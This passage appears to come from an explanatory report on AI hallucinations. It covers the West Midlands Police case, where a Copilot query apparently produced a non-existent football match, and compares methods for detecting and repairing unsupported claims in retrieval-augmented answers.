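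The advisory group was the last possible check. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The committee concluded that the group did not challenge the police enough, though it accepted that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner's evidence.

The claim was unusually easy to check because it concerned a public match in a major competition. Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, asked why nobody had phoned London's Metropolitan Police about its experience of the match. Her remarks are in Parallel Parliament's transcript of the Commons debate, *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026).

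### Two denials and a correction

The JC reported that Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee on 1 December 2025 that the match had never happened. At the same hearing, Guildford attributed the error to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told the MPs, "We do not use AI". When Bradley asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, he replied that, as far as he had been told, it was just a Google search. The force similarly described it to The JC as "a simple internet search".

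Guildford also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee told them that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January. He corrected his evidence on 12 January and apologised.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it intentionally. It also found that people inside the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by the time of the second hearing, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The force had not authorised Copilot's use. On 14 January, The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reported that Guildford had lost the Home Secretary's support. He then retired, and his temporary successor suspended Copilot "until further notice", according to The JC.

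These denials were possible because the report did not record the claim's source. By December, the chief constable was defending the claim without knowing where it came from. If the report had named Copilot in an endnote, as US intelligence rules now require for AI output, the chief constable could have answered the MPs' question at once.

### The report's other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. The other seven concern the disorder in Amsterdam.

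| What the police reported | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| Over 200 of the travelling supporters had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 supporters apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Supporters targeted individuals, not residential communities |
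| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentions an alleged assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

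It is unclear how many of the eight came from AI. Cooke connects Copilot only with the West Ham match. A month later, the committee reported that it had seen confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It doesn't identify them individually, but it writes that an AI search supplied some of the questionable material in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, which included the claim about people thrown into the river.

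The figure of 5,000 officers seems to have been a human error. Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the 5,000 officers they had mentioned to the force were deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. If so, someone in the force attached a real number to the wrong city, much as AI research agents confuse facts when they combine documents.

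Nobody can now check what the Dutch police said in the call on 1 October, because it wasn't recorded and the chief inspector disposed of his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email eight days later. The Dutch police dispute much of the force's account.

Cooke was also told that the force had assessed the official Dutch reports, which confirm that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. So the police made claims that contradicted documents they already had, like the models in the benchmarks that supply the right documents. The available record doesn't show whether Copilot or a person reversed the roles of attacker and victim.

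Some of the most serious failings were omissions. The force had intelligence that people in Birmingham were threatening to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's supporters, and Bradley told the Commons that the force had not passed this on to the advisory group. Checking each sentence in the report against its source would not have revealed this omission.

Cooke concluded, and the committee agreed, that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's supporters. This bias would help explain why exaggerated claims about Amsterdam persisted when official reports contradicted them. It explains the West Ham error less well, because the false match entered the file while the force was still planning to admit the supporters.

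### How much the false claims mattered

The invented match probably did little to cause the ban, although it received a lot of attention. The commanders had known about it since September, but according to Cooke they changed their position after the call with the Dutch police on 1 October. The sentence he quotes from the report gives an opponent, a competition and a date, but mentions no violence. The group received the report eight days after imposing the ban, and the force's briefing on the day of the decision did not contain the errors that first appeared in the report.

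The 24 October report came after the original decision to impose the ban, so it could only have helped to keep the ban in place when the group reconsidered it. Some official statements suggest otherwise. Bradley described the match as one of the reasons cited for the ban, and the IOPC's August update describes the report as having "underpinned the decision".

The claims about Amsterdam mattered more. The committee found that the force's assessment of the Amsterdam disorder was the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban. The letter of 10 October, which contained some of the AI-generated material, reached the group's chair six days before the ban. Cooke found that the force did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in its briefing on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend.

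Even so, the ban might well have happened without Copilot, because the force had other grounds for concern. It had reliable intelligence about local tension and expected large protests. The Dutch police also confirmed to the committee that they had said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they blamed the confrontation between supporters and locals, not just the supporters.

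### What the record shows about Copilot

The official documents refer to a Copilot "search" or "query". None of them reproduces the prompt, Copilot's answer, or any web pages it retrieved or citations it gave. They also don't establish that Copilot searched the web, since an assistant with a search function can answer from its training alone.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that Copilot "combines information from multiple web sources into a single response with linked citations". That describes how the product normally works and isn't evidence about what happened on 5 September. Microsoft also said it could not reproduce the error. This reveals little, because the company was still asking the force for details, and an assistant's answer can change with the wording of the question, the model and the pages available that day.

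At least five explanations fit the published facts. A log of the search would distinguish between them.

| What may have happened | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| A web page listed the match by mistake, and Copilot repeated it | The false match in the retrieved text |
| Copilot found accurate pages about the two clubs and combined them wrongly | Real matches for each club, but none between them |
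| Copilot found nothing useful and answered anyway | Pages that don't answer the question |
| Copilot answered without searching | No retrieved text |
| The intelligence manager misread the answer | A correct answer, or one about something else |

West Ham did play on 9 November 2023, against the Greek club Olympiacos, so at least part of the claim matches a real event. The model may have mixed up two pages, but it could also have learned the date in training.

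If a web page contained the error, Copilot's claim was supported but false, and the remedy would be better sources. If Copilot mixed up accurate pages, the search worked but the error arose in the writing. The interviewee's word "hallucination" could mean either, so the case can't show whether the search or the writing failed, or even whether Copilot retrieved any pages.

Bradley told the Commons that it was for the IOPC to establish how the force had generated the false information. In August, the IOPC reported an allegation that a staff member had taken inaccurate information from AI searches and then done nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including intelligence research and emails, so it may have the missing details. It had not reached findings, and it stressed that its notices to the five people don't necessarily lead to disciplinary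 proceedings.

### How far the case generalises

This case shows that false claims from an AI assistant can pass through a police chain of command and reach people making an operational decision. A single case can't establish how often this happens, and nobody has published how many intelligence reports West Midlands Police or other forces wrote with Copilot's help, or how many of those contained errors.

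The way the case came to light also makes it a poor basis for estimating how common such errors are. An international controversy led MPs, inspectors and journalists to examine one report closely, and most police reports never get such scrutiny. Even then, the force denied using AI until January. Similar errors elsewhere could easily go unnoticed or pass for ordinary mistakes, but this case doesn't show that they are common.

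The inspectorate's full report followed in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks on intelligence produced with AI. It also recommended new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output.

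A declaration would have identified Copilot as the claim's source. Human verification is harder to rely on, because several experienced people had already handled this claim. Bradley advised clicking on the links that an AI tool provides. That would have exposed the false match if Copilot had cited pages that didn't mention it, but not if it had cited a page with the same mistake. Checking either club's fixture list would have exposed the error in both cases.

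## Trials of methods to prevent, detect and repair unsupported claims

After the West Midlands case, the policing inspectorate wanted a person to verify any intelligence produced with AI. Developers can reduce that work by getting the model to write fewer unsupported claims, flagging the ones it still writes, or correcting them before anyone reads the answer.

### Preventing unsupported claims

The simplest method is to tell the model to use only the documents, but this isn't enough. Vectara and FACTS Grounding give every model such an instruction, and even GPT-5.2 failed on 24% of FACTS prompts. Neither benchmark tests the same models without the instruction, so they don't show how many errors it prevented. Bohannon's *Introducing RAG-Verification* puts the remaining error rate at 5% to 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but his company, Primer, sells a product that corrects such errors.

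Instructions can also reduce accuracy. When Lai and Huang prompted GPT-5.1 to check each passage first, its accuracy on true passages about earlier events fell by about 30 percentage points.

Developers can instead require the model to quote its source word for word. A program can then search the source for the quotation, without a second model to judge it. That search would have caught the invented quotation from a Birmingham council spokesperson that Perplexity attributed to the BBC, but not Westlaw's error about Second Life, because the words "full intellectual property protection" do appear in the court's opinion. A model limited to quotation also can't do much of what an analyst needs, such as combining two reports or drawing a conclusion from them.

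A system can also attach a passage to each sentence as it writes. The human scores in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* give some indirect evidence on whether this helps. The four entries with the highest citation precision, 71% to 79%, all cited a passage for every sentence. The organisers' GPT-4o baseline had a precision of 65% and left so many sentences uncited that its recall was 40%. Good support didn't require very short answers. The top entry wrote fewer than five sentences per answer, compared with 14 for the baseline, but the runner-up wrote 13 and scored almost as well. The entries differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of citing every sentence.

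Khan and Bhuyan found with search agents that training a model to give correct answers doesn't necessarily make its citations more faithful. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) mentions another approach, which is to train on preferences between answers with and without hallucinations.

Abstention prevents some right answers as well as wrong ones, and Joren and colleagues' 115 hand-labelled questions can be used to estimate how many. The retrieved text was insufficient for 52 of the questions. If a filter had blocked every answer to those 52, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have given 21 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones, and GPT-4o would have given 8 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones. None of those right answers had support in the text, so an analyst should probably accept losing them, though someone using a general chatbot might not.

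A real filter would do somewhat worse, because the automated labels in that study differed from people's judgments on 7% of the questions. Asking the model to abstain is even less reliable, because GPT-4o often ignored instructions to do so in Belem and colleagues' tests.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The standard way to detect unsupported claims has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
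2. Find the parts of the source that might bear on each claim.
3. Test whether that text entails the claim, which means that the claim follows from it.
4. Flag every claim that fails the test.

In RT4CHART, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, a language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims without seeing the source, so that the source can't influence how it words them. The model has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping one can change what the claim means.

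RT4CHART checks each claim against the whole source instead of searching for likely evidence. It splits the source into overlapping windows, normally of 25 sentences, and a language model compares every claim with every window. A fixed rule then combines the results. A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it. Otherwise, it counts as supported if at least one window supports it. The model then reads the full source and makes the final decision, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look.

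Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a company's policy on free trials, in windows of two sentences. The policy reads, in paraphrase:

- Sentence 1: Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
- Sentence 2: Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
- Sentence 3: The trial lasts 14 days.
- Sentence 4: Users who qualify may request one extension of seven days.

| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Full text |
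|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

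Sentences 1, 2 and 4 support the fourth claim only when read together, so no window supports it, but the full text does. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim fails.

The team tested RT4CHART on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, one with 408 answers and one, which the team made itself, with 2,675. The table compares RT4CHART with Vectara's HHEM and LettuceDetect, an open-source model that marks suspicious words.

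| Detector | 408 answers: faulty ones caught | 408 answers: flags that were right | 2,675 answers: faulty ones caught | 2,675 answers: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 72% | 85% | 92% | 78% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 27% | 100% | 61% | 89% |
| LettuceDetect | 23% | 92% | 55% | 91% |

RT4CHART catches far more faulty answers but raises more false alarms. Most of its lead on the smaller set comes from the model inside it, GPT-4o mini, rather than from splitting answers into claims. GPT-4o mini caught 63% of the faulty answers when the team gave it the source and the answer in one prompt. Splitting helped much more with locating the errors. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the highlighted text matched the human markings, RT4CHART scored 0.40 and the single prompt scored 0.08.

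RAGTruth's original labels appear to miss many errors, which matters for every study using the dataset. In the smaller set, the original annotators marked 86 faulty passages, and a later team marked 865. In the larger set, Yu and colleagues found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original labels show. One answer they newly marked as faulty reported "100 passengers and 5 crew" where the source had 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. The error rates that Niu and colleagues reported for RAGTruth are therefore probably too low.

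The new labels may favour RT4CHART, though. Yu and colleagues reviewed only the answers where a language model disagreed with the original labels, plus a spot check of 70 others. They could therefore have missed errors that language models tend to overlook.

The cost of about one cent per answer is unlikely to be an obstacle. A stronger judge model, GLM-4.7, caught 98% to 99% of the faulty answers, but a third of its flags on the larger set were wrong.

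RT4CHART's known weaknesses matter a lot for intelligence work. It can miss cases where the source hedges and the answer doesn't. For example, one source in the dataset said that a fraternity would have to establish damages if it sued *Rolling Stone* for defamation, but the answer stated flatly that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". RT4CHART also tends to flag good answers when the documents repeat or contradict each other, as those in a file of intelligence reports usually do.

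Some methods use less computation by skipping the entailment test and measuring how similar the answer is to the source. Shen tried this on RAGTruth's question-answering task, scoring each answer by how closely its sentences resembled the retrieved passages. The results were barely better than guessing. GPT-4's faulty answers resembled their sources more than its good ones did, although the test set probably contained only about six faulty ones. One of these, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got a perfect score because it closely followed the wording of the passages, even though it added something they didn't contain.

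### Reading the model's internal activity

Other detectors search the model's internal activity for signs of an unsupported claim, as Sun and colleagues did with attention heads. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, December 2025) presented RAGLens, a detector that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts the numbers representing each token into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise.

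Let $z_{t,k}$ be the strength of feature $k$ at token $t$ of the answer. RAGLens keeps the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the answer:

$$\bar z_k = \max_t z_{t,k}$$

It then selects the features that carry the most information about whether human annotators marked the answer as faulty, and adds up their effects:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{faulty})}{1-P(\text{faulty})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(\bar z_j)$$

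Each $f_j$ is a curve learned from the labelled answers. Because the effects are added together, a developer can see which features raised the estimate and at which words. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source gives no age. Another responds to words taken directly from the source and lowers the estimate.

The usual score for such detectors is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dolly, in the table, is a second set of labelled answers.

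| Answers tested | RAGLens | ReDeEP (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.84 |

RAGLens doesn't transfer well to new kinds of text. When trained on RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions and tested on news summaries, it had an AUC of only 0.54 with Llama 2 7B. Training on varied material helped, but an agency would probably still need labelled examples that resemble its own reports.

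RAGLens also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. It can instead examine the activity of an open model as that model processes an answer written by another model. Xiong and colleagues found that this worked better than prompting the same open model to judge the answer.

The main attraction of internal detectors is speed. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, reduce the answer and the retrieved text to one list of numbers each, $a$ and $d$, and measure the distance between them:

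$$D = \sqrt{(a-d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-d)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how such differences normally vary, so an unusual kind of difference gets more weight. On medical questions, this method took less than a millisecond and had an AUC of 0.94, while a GPT-4o judge took about five seconds and had an AUC of 0.95.

However, the main test was easier than real use because the team created the faulty cases by swapping the retrieved text for passages that contradicted the answer. In a harder test, LatentAudit had the most trouble with answers that the text only partly supported. Its AUC for these answers was between 0.82 and 0.86 on questions that require combining documents.

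*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier text contributed to each part of an answer. Unsupported parts depended more on what the model had already written, and less on the source, than supported parts did. This is consistent with RAGTruth, where errors in summaries and question answering were concentrated towards the end of the response.

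The scores for RT4CHART and for the internal detectors aren't comparable, even where both come from RAGTruth, because the studies used different labels, answers and measures.

### How often people and models agree about support

All these scores treat human labels as correct. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* tested how far that is justified. NIST assessors and GPT-4o independently judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage, labeling each pair as full, partial or no support. They gave the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three labels, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33.

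GPT-4o labeled 18% of the pairs as having no support, while the human assessors gave that label to 35%. On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's label.

The researchers then had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements. On pairs from the first group, this person sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%. Assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. In one case they found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. They also sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they knew it to be true. GPT-4o typically erred by ignoring the end of a sentence, confusing similar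 terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or giving partial credit when the passage was merely on the same theme.

One person's second opinion shows that the human labels contain many errors, though it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was the better judge. A detector that disagrees with the labels may sometimes be right.

People and GPT-4o agreed much better on which systems were best. They would put a randomly chosen pair of systems in the same order about nine times in ten, because many errors on individual sentences cancel out in an average. Automated judges are therefore useful for choosing between products, but they don't help a reader who needs to know whether a particular sentence has support.

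High raw agreement can also be due largely to chance. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that an automated judge matched human labels 86.7% of the time on a task about the trustworthiness of news. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best automated entries at TREC 2025 agreed with people only 30% to 34% of the time on a different task, judging whether passages are relevant to a question.

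### When unsupported claims are rare

A detector with good scores can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims in a set of summaries are unsupported, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the supported claims. It would flag 16 unsupported claims and 49 supported ones.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
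| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, or about one in four. In general, if a share $r$ of claims is unsupported, and the detector catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

Checking only the flagged claims still saves a reader considerable time. Checking 65 claims instead of 1,000 finds 80% of the unsupported claims and, at two minutes per claim, takes a little over two hours instead of 33. A reader who has time for only 20 flags, picked at random, would find about five unsupported claims and leave 15 in the text. It would be better to start with the flags that have the highest risk scores, or with the claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

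False alarms also wear people down. Someone who has just checked four flagged claims and found them all supported may accept the fifth without checking it. Four of the 935 claims without a flag are also unsupported. That rate, about one in 234, is much lower than the original one in 50, but a reader who takes the absence of a flag as proof of support will miss all four.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching extra errors does. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of supported claims instead of 5%, about 62% of its flags would be right. If it caught every unsupported claim but still wrongly flagged 5% of supported ones, 29% would be right. On a weaker system, with 200 unsupported claims in 1,000, 80% of the original detector's flags would be right. Precision measured on a benchmark with many errors is therefore a poor guide to how the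 detector will do on a system that makes few.

Mulakkayala and colleagues used the language model Qwen 2.5 32B to check 6,921 claims from RAGTruth answers, 17% of which overlapped with text that human annotators had marked as faulty. The model flagged 86% of those claims and 27% of the others, so 40% of its flags were right. If only 2% of claims were unsupported and these rates stayed the same, about 6% of its flags would be right. The true figures are probably somewhat better, since RAGTruth's original labels miss many errors and some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right.

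### Deleting, replacing or rewriting flagged claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues went on to compare three repairs in August 2026. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. The checker marked 3,014 claims as unsupported, and the team treated these in three ways:

- Deletion removed every marked claim.
- Replacement put the closest matching text from the source in its place. If that failed a second check, the claim was gone.
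- Rewriting had a smaller model reword the claim. A filter rejected any new version with names, dates or numbers that weren't in the source, and rejected claims then went through replacement.

Three language models judged whether the repaired answers still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, according to Qwen | According to Llama | According to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
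| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Deletion | 62% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replacement | 72% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewriting | 79% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

Deletion removed the most errors and the most content. The methods ranked in the same order under all three judges, although the difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance with Llama as the judge. The size of the improvement varied widely between judges. It was largest with Qwen, perhaps partly because the same Qwen model was also the checker.

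By Qwen's count, rewriting lowered the share of faulty answers by about 1.4 percentage points for each 1% of claims lost, compared with 1.0 for deletion. But it still deleted more than half of the marked claims, because the small model often produced no new wording or produced wording that failed the checks.

Successful rewrites could be very good. One corrected an instruction to scroll to the "Default browser" section by changing it to "Web browser", the name used in the source. Replacement was clumsier, and in one case it swapped a claim about a restaurant's classy ambiance for a sentence about its overwhelming menu. The new sentence counted as kept content even though it was about something else.

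The repairs also changed answers that may not have needed repair. Human annotators had found no errors in 176 of the 916 answers, but the checker marked at least one claim in 83.5% of these, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. The judges thought most of the 176 were faulty before repair, so it isn't clear how much of the deleted text was sound.

No human rated whether the repaired answers were still useful. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that developers can improve a system's score on a hallucination measure as much as they like by having it delete more claims. They didn't test deleting the same number of claims at random, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from shortening the answers.

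Xiong and colleagues used human graders, but for only 45 answers. They had Llama 2 7B revise its own answers after a warning from RAGLens. The graders found errors in 32 of the original answers, in 28 after a general warning, and in 25 when the warning also pointed to the suspicious words. More precise warnings seem to help, but most of the faulty answers still had errors after revision. A current model would probably make better use of the warnings.

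### Primer's product for the US Army

Primer, which sells AI software to the US government, markets its checker, RAG-Verification or RAG-V, to the Army and other defence customers. Bohannon's white paper describes a version of the standard algorithm with a repair step. A language model checks all the claims in an answer at once, gives a yes or no for each and explains its decision. If a claim fails, the system rewrites only the sentence that contains it and checks the whole text again, repeating as often as necessary. The most rewrites Primer had seen was six.

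In one example, a source reports an FSB allegation that British special forces had tried to help Ukrainian troops land on a sandbar. The faulty answer reverses the roles, with Ukrainian special forces helping a British operation. RAG-V also flags true additions that the source doesn't state, such as an explanation that the FSB is Russia's federal security service.

The company's figures for how well RAG-V works have varied a lot.

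| Source | Claimed result |
|---|---|
| Primer blog, July 2024 | Corrects around 95% of inaccuracies on the first attempt |
| Primer blog, September 2024 | Cuts the hallucination rate in half |
| Chief executive in Defense News, October 2024 | 0.3%, compared with 10% on many platforms |
| Army white paper, undated | 0.1%, down from roughly 10% |

The July figure comes from Primer (2024), the September figure from Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024), and the interview from Ceder's *Primer AI introduces ‘near-zero hallucination’ update to AI platform* (2024). Primer later added a note to its copy of Ceder's article, saying it had shifted its focus from specific percentages to transparency and traceability.

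These are a vendor's claims, and the white paper gives no test data. It doesn't state how many answers Primer tested, who judged them, or whether 0.1% is a share of claims or of answers. No independent test of RAG-V seems to have been published. Breaking Defense (2024) carried a sponsored post about the product's benefits.

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% requires finding and fixing 99% of errors. RT4CHART caught 92% of faulty answers on its better dataset with its usual judge. At that detection rate, even perfect repairs would leave an error rate of 0.8%, eight times Primer's figure. RAG-V may well be better than RT4CHART, or its test questions may have been easier.

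Primer's method of measurement could also explain the low figure. In its July 2024 post, the company says it knows GPT-4's error rate because it built an automated fact-checking pipeline. If the same kind of pipeline both corrected the answers and counted the remaining errors, it would miss the same errors both times. A citation filter at TREC inflated one system's automated score in a similar way. A buyer could settle the question by having analysts check a few hundred RAG-V answers against their sources without seeing RAG-V's verdicts.

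### Summaries that pass every check and still mislead

A claim-by-claim check normally passes a claim if some passage supports it, even if other documents disagree. Suppose nine reports estimate that a strike injured fewer than 10 people, and a tenth estimates 70. A summary could say "One report put the number of injured at 70" and leave out the nine lower estimates. Every sentence in it would be supported, but the summary would still mislead readers. In the Orlec bridge example, the check would likewise accept the two texts as separate sources, although both repeat one driver's account.

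RT4CHART's stricter rule for combining windows doesn't solve this. Any contradiction outweighs any support, so the plain claims that the strike injured 70 people and that it injured fewer than 10 both fail. The full reading might resolve the conflict, but RT4CHART tends to make mistakes when documents conflict. The best sentence would report both figures and how many sources gave each, and checking it requires looking at all ten reports together.

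The missing evidence may also be outside the retrieved text. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The text checker put the probability of support at 93%, because the retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition linked to aspirin in such children. A second check, against a database of medical facts, gave the claim a score of only 5%. The combined estimate fell to 18%, low enough to reject the claim.

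That remedy depends on how complete the database is. Ji and colleagues tried two databases, which covered 63% and 94% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims. With the smaller database, the measured share of contradicted claims rose from 15% to 27% for one model, which they attribute to false contradictions where the database had gaps. They therefore let the database overrule the text only when the two clearly conflict. Where the database changed a verdict, the new verdict matched human judgement 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the old one.

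Omissions are harder to detect, because a claim-by-claim check covers only what the model wrote. The TREC organisers measure them by comparing each report with a list of key facts it should contain, but an analyst with a new question usually has no such list.
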